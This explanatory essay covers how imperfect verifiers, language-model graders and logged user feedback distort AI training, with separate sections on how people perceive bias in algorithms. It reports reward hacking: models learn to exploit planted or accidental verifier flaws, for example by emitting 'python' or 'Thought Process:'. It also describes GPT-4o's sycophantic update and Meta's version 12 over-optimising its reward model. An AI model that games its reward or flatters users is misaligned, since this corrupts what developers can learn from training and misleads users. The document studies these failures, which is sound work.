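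Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They took the answers containing a trigger and averaged the advantages that a perfect verifier would have given them. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so their true advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If a trigger appears in both correct answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If it appears only in a wrong answer, its conditional advantage is −1.

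They then trained about 60 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show how conditional advantage and frequency work together.

| Phrase the verifier always accepts | Share of answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
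| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "Let me verify" was rare and appeared with wrong answers, so correct answers displaced it before the model could exploit it. "Reason step by" was just as unhelpful but common enough to take over, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. A developer who measured the verifier's errors before training would have seen roughly the same error rate for both phrases, but the first model finished at 68% and the second at 2%.

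A second test supports this. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted, allowing only overestimates or only underestimates. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models did worse than with the full range, apparently because the reward pulled their answers in one direction.

Using a perfect verifier in one of every ten steps largely rescued the models that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse took one in every two. The main results also held for a model with 32 billion parameters. However, all the experiments used arithmetic and faults the researchers planted, and real verifiers can have several faults at once. A developer with a real verifier would also have no perfect one for comparison, and Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone isn't enough to identify the wrong answers a verifier has accepted.

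### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

Several studies reach a more comfortable conclusion. Let a be the probability that a verifier accepts a wrong answer and b the probability that it rejects a correct one. If these errors are random, a wrong answer earns a on average and a correct answer earns 1 − b. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

With a and b both at 20%, J is 0.6. Correct answers still receive more reward on average, so the model learns to give them, though from a weaker signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that such errors mainly affect how fast the model learns, as long as J is above zero. If J is zero, the model learns nothing, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers.

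Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how grading errors affect training on programming problems. They reversed all the verdicts on a group of answers with probability p. With p up to 20%, the trained model scored within about 1 percentage point of one trained on correct verdicts, and at 30% it scored within about 2. The uncertainty was larger than these differences, so the loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points. Reversing a group's verdicts flips the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one. At 20%, it is 60% of its true size and has the correct sign.

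The formula for J fails for Egashira and colleagues' "python" verifier because a changes during training. At first, few wrong answers contain the word, so a is small and J is close to 1, which predicts excellent results. As the model learns to use the word, a approaches 1 and J approaches 0. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, so their model had no fixed mistake to learn, and they note that they did not study persistent blind spots.

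They included one experiment that was more realistic, in which a language model predicted whether the code would pass. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter grader, compared with 0.900 with real tests. Each result comes from a single training run.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) moves on to medical, legal and financial questions that have no single correct answer. A language model checks each response against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. A medical rubric might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and deduct 3 for recommending an unsuitable drug. A response that did both would earn (5 − 3)/5 = 0.4. Whoever writes the rubric makes a value judgement about how much one mistake matters compared with another.

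The researchers trained models with up to a dozen different graders and had three leading language models score the results. An inexpensive grader, Gemma 4 26B, produced models that scored an average of 0.01 below those trained with the best grader, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the leading models would have. This is encouraging, though the researchers singled out this grader after seeing how well its models had done. Other graders failed badly, and one made the smallest model worse than before training.

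A grader's agreement with the leading models poorly predicted whether training with it would fail. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B scored about 0.76 on a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, as did Qwen3 8B when it graded the answers of a copy of itself in training. The model trained with Gemma did well, but the one trained with Qwen3 ended up below its starting point. The researchers don't explain this failure, but it fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that two verifiers with similar error rates can have opposite effects.

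The results of these papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. The April study shows that models can learn despite many random errors, and the September study shows that some cheap graders don't make the errors that ruin training. Neither study tested what happens when a model finds a grader's mistake that it can exploit. The September study would also have missed any mistake that its graders share with the leading models, because it used those models' verdicts as the reference. Two human experts checked 50 of these verdicts and found no errors, which is reassuring, but 50 is a very small sample.

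It is less clear how often models find exploitable mistakes in ordinary verifiers. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained models on programming problems using either the original tests, about 3 per problem, or an extended set of about 105 per problem. They report that the original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger model might have found an exploit that these missed.

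Gupta and Joshi also describe a group of errors that a model can neither exploit nor avoid. In one study, researchers used the model's own mistakes as reference answers. Performance fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Gupta and Joshi conclude that an error does the most harm when a model can find and reproduce it. That seems right, but 44 of the 46 studies they reviewed that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems.

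### Language models as graders

Developers also use language models to grade mathematics, partly because rule-based programs reject some correct answers. But language models tend to introduce a different error, accepting wrong answers. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, which used 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

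Automatic graders make some mistakes that no human marker would make. Language models used as graders have accepted "answers" consisting of a single colon, or of an opening phrase with nothing after it. Llama-3-70B accepted such empty responses about 81% of the time and GPT-4o about 15%. When researchers trained a model with a grader that had this weakness, which nobody had planted, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

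Other errors are preferences, which matter most in tasks such as writing, where people also disagree. *PromptOps* (2026) lists three ways language models deviate systematically from human judges: they are influenced by which response comes first, by length and fluency, and by whether a response comes from their own model family. A more capable grader doesn't necessarily lack these preferences. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) also points out that good results from large models don't show that small ones are reliable.

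A developer can detect the first preference without human help by swapping the order of the responses. Preferences that all graders share are harder to find. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared ratings of how verbose a text was with its actual length. The correlation was 0.87 for language models but 0.44 for people, who evidently don't consider every long text wordy. Averaging several graders won't correct a tendency they have in common. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined votes were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

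Favouritism is hard to measure because a model may rate its own family's work highly when that work really is better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher than other models' texts, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between the texts. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) estimated the true quality of each response from the ratings of three other language models. This method can reveal a preference peculiar to one grader, but not one it shares with the three reference models.

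*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared how people and language models judged short stories. Seven students read 60 pairs of stories. In each pair, one story was by a "reasoning" model, which had extra training in working problems out, and the other was by an older or more basic model. The students gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes, while a panel of language models preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%). The panel's preference was partly related to sentence length.

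The two percentages exaggerate the disagreement. The students barely agreed with one another, while the panel, like the sensor in the earlier worked example, may have turned a small but consistent difference into a nearly unanimous result. But when DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was compared with DeepSeek-V3, the panel chose R1 in 19 of 20 cases, while the students gave it only 42.9% of their votes. With so few stories, the students could have actually preferred R1 slightly, but it is very unlikely that they preferred it as strongly as the panel did.

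The researchers had also validated the panel beforehand on an earlier set of stories whose quality varied more, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with average human ratings. But agreement on easy comparisons didn't guarantee agreement on close ones, and training consists largely of close ones because the program compares several answers by the same model to the same question.

Language models sometimes match human graders well. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people scored a sample of work that participants had produced with AI help, without knowing which model each participant had used. A language model agreed with these raters about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored work done with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the raters did, and work done with Claude models 0.15 points higher, but the difference between these two gaps was not statistically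 significant.

A grader that scores every answer too high by the same amount would do little harm in group-relative training. If it adds 0.3 points to every answer, the group's mean also rises by 0.3, and subtracting the mean removes the error. Favouritism towards a model family mostly cancels out as well, because all the answers in a group come from the same model. A preference for longer sentences doesn't cancel out, because sentence length varies within a group, so training will push the model towards longer sentences.

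## Chatbots trained on logged user behaviour

A verifier can check a sum or run a program, but many questions people ask chatbots have no reference answer. Developers often pay annotators to compare answers to such questions. Logs of user behaviour are much cheaper, because millions of people already rate answers, copy them, reply or leave.

### From a click to a reward

A company can't train a chatbot directly on old ratings, because the chatbot keeps producing new answers that nobody has rated. The company first trains a reward model, a program that predicts how users would react to an answer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) explains how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model takes the conversation so far, x, and the chatbot's answer, y, and produces a score u, which σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns into the probability of a thumbs-up.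 Training uses the same penalty as in the earlier blood test example, with σ(u) as the model's output and a label s that is 1 if the user gave a thumbs-up and 0 if not. If 3% of similar answers got a thumbs-up, the reward model learns to predict 0.03. It can then score new answers, and a developer can train the chatbot to give answers with higher scores.

Here most users have s = 0, which covers both those who disliked the answer and those who liked it but didn't click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users ever rate an answer.

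A thumbs-up is an opinion the user volunteers, while copying an answer or replying to it is implicit feedback. Both are proxies for the answer's quality, and each depends on an assumption about why the user did it.

| Logged behaviour | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | People approve of good answers | The answer flatters the user |
| Thumbs-down | People disapprove of bad answers | The answer is correct but unwelcome |
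| Another message within ten minutes | People keep talking when they are satisfied | The answer was unclear, so the user has to ask again |
| Copying text | People copy what they find useful | The user copies a false claim to check it elsewhere |
| Spending a long time on an answer | People read more of what they like | The answer is long or confusing |

### Position bias in search clicks

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots did. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eye movements of 29 students as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more.

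The first result may simply have been better. To test this, the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results for some students in a second group. The average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03. In a list of ten, it would have stayed at 2.66 if the students had cared only about position and moved to about 8.3 if they had cared only about content. This comparison is rough, because only a handful of students saw each version and people tend to read from the top, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that clicks are "informative but biased".

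Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, developed what has become a standard correction. In its simplest form, they assume that people click a result if they see it and find it relevant:

P(click) = p_k × P(relevant)

where p_k is the chance that a person looks at position k. The correction counts each click as 1/p_k clicks. Suppose 1,000 people do a search. Everyone sees page A at the top, and 30% find it relevant, so it gets 300 clicks. Only 20% see page B in fifth place, and half of them find it relevant, so it gets 100. Raw clicks make A look three times as good. After weighting, A still has 300 but B has 100/0.2 = 500, which correctly puts B ahead.

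To estimate p_k, the search engine occasionally swaps the top result with one lower down. If a page gets 30 clicks per 100 searches in first place and 6 in fifth, then p_5 is a fifth of p_1. The swap measures the whole effect of position, including people's trust in whatever comes first. The correction can therefore account for trust too, if trust increases clicks on good and bad pages by the same proportion.

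In simulations, extra clicks hardly improved a system trained without the correction, as one would expect with systematic error. The corrected system kept improving until it came close to one trained on complete human ratings. The researchers also tested both systems on a live search engine for scientific articles. Users' clicks favoured the corrected system in 95 searches and the uncorrected one in 60, with 102 ties.

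To separate a page's relevance from the effect of its position, a developer has to show the same page, or at least similar pages, in different positions. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, analyse a type of model common in industry, which adds a score for position to a score for relevance and converts the sum into a click probability. If the pages shown in third place, and pages like them, never appear anywhere else, one can raise the score for third place by 1 and lower the relevance of those pages by 1 without changing any predicted click probability. The log then can't show whether the clicks came from the pages or their position. If the model also describes users' behaviour wrongly, the ranking that produced the log can make the bias worse.

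Results from the Chinese search engine Baidu are less encouraging. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested several corrections on Baidu's logs and found strong position bias. Correcting for it improved predictions of what users would click, but didn't consistently improve rankings when judged against experts' ratings for about 7,000 searches. An old formula that scores pages by matching words did better than every model the study trained on clicks.

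One possible reason is that the experts rated many pages that users would never have seen. Another is that users and experts want different things. If so, correcting for position still leaves a gap between what users click and what experts consider relevant. The experts may not be the better reference, since only the user knows why they searched.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

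OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of w, the total rewards are

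frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins once w is greater than 1/3. If two new signals both favoured flattery in this way, each with a weight of 0.2, neither would be enough alone, but their combined weight of 0.4 would make the flattering answer win. This would fit OpenAI's remark that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier chats. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so in general. The company didn't publish the weights or report retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy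 came from that data.

OpenAI's pre-release checks mostly looked good. In A/B tests, which compare users who get a new version with users who keep the old one, those who tried the update seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which could easily share the flaw in the new reward, just as counting mouse movements would share the flaws of counting keystrokes.

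Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were mainly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, which the release process didn't specifically test for. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' impressions, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It has since committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good.

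This somewhat supports the view that automation hides bias, because favourable numbers led OpenAI to discount its testers' warning. It doesn't show that testers are generally more reliable than user data. Testers may also have felt that harmless updates were slightly off, and OpenAI doesn't say how often that happened.

### Meta's social chatbots

OpenAI considered it a failure when its model pleased users too much. Meta, by contrast, wanted its AI characters to increase engagement. Nie and colleagues measure the breadth of engagement by how regularly people use the characters, and its depth by how much they use them if they use them at all. Choosing this goal is a value judgement, because it counts someone chatting for two hours instead of one as a success, whether or not they are glad of it afterwards.

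The choice also affected the model's abilities. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on. That may not matter much for a character meant to entertain people, and Meta wasn't trying to improve the model's mathematics. Later versions became much better at following the instructions people wrote for their characters.

Meta's main reward came from trained annotators, who saw two answers and chose the more engaging one. The reward model learned to give the chosen answer a higher score r by minimising

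−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the scores differ by 1, the model predicts that an annotator will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

The annotators often disagreed, but this did little harm. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of answers. A reward model trained only on unanimous judgements matched unanimous judgements on new pairs 70.9% of the time. A model trained on one randomly chosen annotator's judgement of each pair matched them 71.0% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have acted like random error.

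Meta also tried to predict five kinds of user behaviour: sending another message within ten minutes, reacting with a heart, giving a thumbs-up, giving a thumbs-down and writing feedback. Predictions of further messages and thumbs-ups worked best, and they broadly matched the annotators' judgements of which versions were better. But the researchers found four biases in the user signals.

Users often left a clarifying question unrated but gave the final answer a thumbs-up, so the reward model learned to give higher scores to wordy answers than to useful questions. Users also often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so the model learned to give those higher scores too. Nie and colleagues link this to ChatGPT's sycophancy, though OpenAI doesn't mention the timing of ratings. Both biases resemble position bias in search,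 but here the position is a point in a conversation.

The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model could therefore predict ratings from the activity alone, regardless of the answer's quality. It also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation.

Group-relative training should mostly cancel out these last two biases, because it compares answers that have the same activity and history. However, it would not cancel out a preference for saying good night.

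Version 12 was optimised too strongly for its reward. Before each release, Meta measured how often its reward models scored the new version's answers higher than the old version's. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65% for successful versions. For version 12, it was 70.7% on conversations from users but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement breadth rose by 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had increased depth by 18.2%.

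The researchers concluded that version 12 had learned to exploit errors in the reward model. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. But the main reward was based on paid annotators' judgements, so this failure is not clear evidence against user signals in particular.

Meta noticed the problem because it measured engagement separately from the reward. But engagement is a poor check on the goal itself. If a character kept people talking by flattering them or making them feel guilty about leaving, the A/B test would show an improvement.

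After these results, Meta kept the annotators' preferences as the main reward and decided not to use the user signals directly in reinforcement learning. It used predictions of thumbs-ups and further messages to help rank several answers to the same message, then trained the chatbot on the best ones. This limits the damage a faulty signal can do, because the signal only helps to choose among answers the models have already produced.

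Correcting the reward may not be enough. The researchers tried to stop a chatbot from using more and more emojis by deleting emojis from its answers before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded the chatbot was imitating emojis from earlier in the conversations, so they began to clean up the conversations too.

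### Mouse movements and gaze

Recording behaviour is easiest to justify as a supplement to people's stated opinions. Chang and colleagues built a website that recorded people's mouse movements and, through a webcam, where they were looking while they questioned chatbots about unfamiliar topics. The dataset contains 1,336 questions from 59 paid online workers. For 695 of the questions, a worker saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which was better.

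The researchers then trained models to predict the worker's choice. Guessing would be right half the time. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, while one that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. Workers tended to spend longer on an answer they liked and to read more of it.

The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the cases on which they later tested the model, and this can inflate accuracy. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%, still a real gain of about 5 percentage points over text alone. The task is difficult, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much larger language model, reached only 53% from the text.

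Mouse data was more useful than gaze data from the webcam. Accuracy was 63% without gaze data and 61% without mouse data. This is convenient for companies, since a website can record the mouse without a camera. But with long answers, people have to move the mouse into the text box to scroll, so the mouse follows their eyes fairly closely. With short answers, mouse and gaze were only weakly related, and the model relied more on gaze.

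Screen layout also affected how people read. They focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer but a little further down in the left-hand one, which they also read faster. A company that moved its text box or made its answers longer would therefore change the signal even if users' opinions stayed the same. A model trained on the old layout might wrongly treat this as a change in quality.

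Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Another language model scored their answers from 1 to 10. Training on preferences predicted from text alone raised the average score by 0.12. The gain was 0.35 when the predictions also used mouse data, but only 0.19 when they used both mouse and gaze data, possibly because the webcam data were noisy. In a small check, human judges rated answers to 30 questions. A model trained with both mouse and gaze data improved, while one trained with predictions from text alone got worse.

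The study still relied on workers' stated preferences as labels. The recordings helped to predict those preferences, so they could let a company learn from the many users who never rate an answer. But the recordings can't correct a bias in the preferences. If workers prefer flattering answers, a better prediction of their preferences will reward flattery more reliably. The researchers also warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

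### Correcting for people who don't respond

Few companies will have a stated preference for every recording, so some researchers try to work out what silence means. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method for signals such as copying. They assume that a user copies an answer only if the user likes it and is inclined to act:

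copy = liked × acted

Here "liked" and "acted" are each 1 or 0. If a user copied an answer, they both liked it and acted on it. If they didn't copy it, there are three possibilities: they liked it but were not inclined to act, disliked it but would have copied a better one, or disliked it and would not have copied any answer.

Suppose users like 60 of 100 factual answers and 60 of 100 conversational ones. They copy half the factual answers they like, perhaps to paste into a document, but only 5% of the conversational answers they like. The log then shows 30 copies of factual answers and 3 of conversational ones. If a developer treats every uncopied answer as bad, factual answers will look ten times as good as conversational ones.

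The method estimates two probabilities for each answer: that the user likes it (a) and that the user is inclined to act (t). If the user didn't copy the answer, the probability that they liked it anyway is

a(1 − t) / (1 − at)

In the example, the probability that an uncopied answer was liked is 0.6 × 0.95/0.97, or about 0.59, for a conversational answer and 0.6 × 0.5/0.7, or about 0.43, for a factual one. Training counts each uncopied answer as that fraction of a liked answer, so the 97 uncopied conversational answers count as 57 liked ones and the 70 uncopied factual answers count as 30. Adding the 3 copied conversational answers and the 30 copied factual ones brings the total for each type to 60.

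It is difficult to know a and t because the log shows only that users copied 3% of conversational answers. They could have liked 60% and copied 5% of those, or liked 5% and copied 60% of those. Swapping a and t gives the same copy rate, so the copy rate alone can't show which is which. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if its estimates of the group probabilities are correct, but those probabilities are much of what a developer would want to find out.

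They tested the new method on three public datasets of rated answers, hiding the ratings and simulating which users would respond. On one dataset, it explained 52% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 48% for the best existing alternative and 15% for a reward model that treated silence as dislike. The new method's advantage over that model was largest when few satisfied users responded, as is usual with chatbots.

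These are good results, but the simulated users followed the method's central assumption that nobody copies an answer they dislike. Real users copy faulty code to search for the error, or copy an absurd answer to show a friend. The researchers acknowledge that accidental clicks would also break the assumption. In the simulation, the chance of responding depended on the user's known preference. In real use, it may also depend on the task, the device and the person's habits.

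A company could check the estimates by asking a random sample of users whether they liked an answer they hadn't copied. This would supply information that the ordinary log lacks, as swapping results does for search clicks. Some users would ignore the question, and they might differ from those who replied, so the company would also need to find out why people don't answer surveys.

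## How people judge bias that comes from a machine

A company will run a survey like that only if someone there doubts the log. People who think automation hides bias expect less doubt when a machine produced the data. Psychologists have tested a related idea. They described the same unequal decision to two groups of people, telling one group that a person made it and the other that an algorithm did.

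### Less bias and less outrage

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people see less bias in a decision when it comes from an algorithm, because they expect algorithms to treat everyone equally. Members of stigmatised groups expected this too. This expectation also made people more likely to endorse stereotypes and less willing to act against a possibly discriminatory outcome. For example, someone who is sure that a hiring program treats women fairly may conclude that few women pass because women are less suited to the job.

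Jago and Laurin (2022), in *Assumptions About Algorithms' Capacity for Discrimination*, reached a similar result in seven studies. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, found in three studies with 1,107 participants that women were more likely to choose an algorithm to evaluate them if the alternative was a man. That could be a sensible choice for a woman who has met biased men and has no information about the algorithm.

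*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports the most detailed experiments. In the main scenario, an outside audit finds that a software company hires almost no women. Some participants read that a human resources specialist had rated applications from one to five stars and systematically given women fewer. The others read that a self-learning algorithm had done this. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, or from 1 to 7 in the last row. The effect size d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

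| Participants analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 230 Americans | How much it discriminated | 80 | 89 | 0.41 |
| The same 230 | How objective it was | 51 | 25 | 1.04 |
| The same 230 | How prejudiced its motives were | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| 770 Americans | Their outrage at the discrimination | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| 225 North American men | The company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |
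| 155 Norwegian technology workers | Their outrage, in a similar scenario | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.34 |

These effects are small to moderate, except the one for objectivity. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.42 means that about 62% of the time, a random person who read about the specialist would be more outraged than one who read about the algorithm. Participants were asked whether the decision-maker was "data-driven" and relied on facts, and almost any algorithm is data-driven, so the wording partly explains the objectivity result.

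Among the first 240 participants, the difference in outrage was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), so the researchers recruited more, which somewhat raises the risk of a false positive. But five further studies of race, age and gender discrimination found the same effect. The largest, with 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, found only a small effect (d = 0.26).

Participants were less outraged at the algorithm mainly because they thought it was less prejudiced. In another experiment, 783 people rated their outrage at identical discrimination on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.85 when a human discriminated and 5.52 when an algorithm did. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.83 when participants read that it came from a firm known for its hostility to women, and fell to 4.96 when they read that the firm was run by women and paid both sexes equally.

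Outrage that depends on motive is a poor guide to systematic error. Oximeters read too high on dark skin and medical bills understate Black patients' illness, and neither error requires anyone to dislike Black patients. It is still reasonable to blame a prejudiced person more than a program. Bigman and colleagues do not call their participants irrational, and their liability question specified that the law required intent.

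Companies also gain less from using an algorithm than the first results suggest. When 458 people rated their outrage at a company, it started higher if the company screened applications with an algorithm (24) rather than a specialist (11). After they learned of the discrimination, it rose to 64 with the algorithm and 60 with the specialist, a difference that could be chance. The increase was smaller for the algorithm, but the company ended up no better off. When 211 other participants judged two companies side by side, they rated the one with the algorithm slightly less harshly for discriminating (54 against 60), but also praised it less for treating women well.

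### Seeing one's own bias in an algorithm

*People see more of their biases in algorithms* (Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge, 2024) appears to show the opposite. It reports nine experiments with more than 6,000 participants (described in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*). In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host whose name was distinctively African American or white. They then learned that a host's race can affect ratings like theirs, looked at a set of ratings, and judged on a seven-point scale how likely it was that bias had influenced that set.

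One group of participants saw their own ratings, correctly labelled. Two other groups also saw their own ratings, but one believed an algorithm had produced them and the other believed another person had. A fourth group saw the ratings of a real algorithm trained on their choices. People saw more bias in ratings they attributed to an algorithm than in those they recognised as their own, even when the ratings were the same. Later experiments found the same effect for age, gender and attractiveness.

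In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge explains that people judge themselves by what they remember thinking. A participant who doesn't remember considering race will conclude that it played no part. Participants have no such memories to consult for an algorithm or a stranger, so they have to look at the ratings. The tendency to see less bias in one's own ratings persisted when participants could earn a bonus for matching the judgement of someone else who had seen the same ratings, so it was probably not just a wish to look good. It disappeared for defensible influences such as star ratings, which people thought had affected them as much as they had affected the algorithm.

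In the last experiment, participants could correct the ratings, and they were more likely to do so if they thought an algorithm had produced them. The corrected ratings were less biased as a result. This result is direct evidence against the strongest form of the concealment view.

### Which conditions separate the results

The two sets of experiments differ mostly in what they compare the algorithm with. Bigman and colleagues compared it with a stranger, while Celiktutan and colleagues, for their main result, compared it with the participants themselves. When Celiktutan and colleagues compared it with other people, participants saw the same amount of bias in both. So an employer may be more critical of a program trained on her own past hiring than she was of herself, while a member of the public may be more forgiving of the program than of the employer.

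That still leaves a small conflict, since Bigman and colleagues' participants thought the algorithm discriminated less than a stranger did. One possible reason is that the Airbnb raters knew their algorithm had learned from people, whereas the hiring algorithm was described only as "self-learning". But Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, told some of their 716 participants that hiring algorithms learn from past human decisions, and it made no difference to their views. The question participants were asked seems to matter more. The Airbnb raters judged whether race had influenced a set of numbers in front of them. Bigman and colleagues' hiring experiment included a similar question, about unequal treatment, and the gap between algorithm and person was smaller on that question than on the one about prejudice.

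In *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues (2026) combined 53 studies with 24,578 participants. On average, people rated algorithmic decisions about staff and applicants as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, though this depended on the type of interaction and on how much of the decision the algorithm made. Someone can believe, without contradiction, that an algorithm treats everyone alike and that this makes it unfair, because it ignores individual circumstances.

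This doesn't explain the result of Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), whose participants judged an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same biased mistake. Perhaps a general dislike of algorithms sometimes outweighs the belief that they have no prejudices. *Artificial fairness?*, a study of police decisions, found no significant difference in perceived bias between decisions made with and without an algorithm. Participants rated a decision as less biased if it turned out well, whoever had made it.

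The newest evidence mostly supports Bigman and colleagues on moral reactions. In a Chinese paper, *人工智能决策的道德缺失效应及其机制与应对策略*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that people react less strongly to immoral decisions by AI than by humans because they think AI has less capacity to act and feel. Making the AI seem more human while also adjusting people's expectations strengthened the reaction. When Bigman and colleagues used a humanlike description alone, people attributed more prejudice to the algorithm, but their outrage did not change. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) reports that people of every political leaning condemn algorithms that discriminate openly.

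### When nobody points out the bias

In most of these experiments, the researchers told participants about the bias or at least where to look for it. Distortions in training data rarely come with such a warning. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people react to a known bias than of whether they would discover one.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a hiring experiment, comes closer to the second question. Participants received applicants' scores from a biased system and could edit them. Those who didn't explicitly notice the bias edited the scores as if the system's errors were random rather than systematic. Editing this way may fix a few odd scores but leave most of the gap between the groups. Participants with a more favourable attitude towards the disadvantaged applicants were more likely to notice the bias, and they corrected more of it.

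People may also fail to notice a biased algorithm's effect on their own judgement. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which people worked with accurate, biased and noisy algorithms. Participants believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one (d = 0.57), but the biased one had increased their bias about as much as the accurate one had increased their accuracy (d = −0.01 for the difference). These results do not show that a biased human adviser would have been easier to spot, so they support only part of the claim that machines hide bias.

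### Rerunning the decision

People may find it easier to test a machine for bias than a person, even if they are slower to suspect it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue that human decisions are so ambiguous that courts often can't tell whether anyone has discriminated. A manager who rejects a woman can cite her experience or her "fit", and may sincerely believe that was the reason. An algorithm needs a specified objective and data to learn from, and an investigator can examine both. The investigator can also change one fact about an applicant and run the algorithm again to see whether the decision changes.

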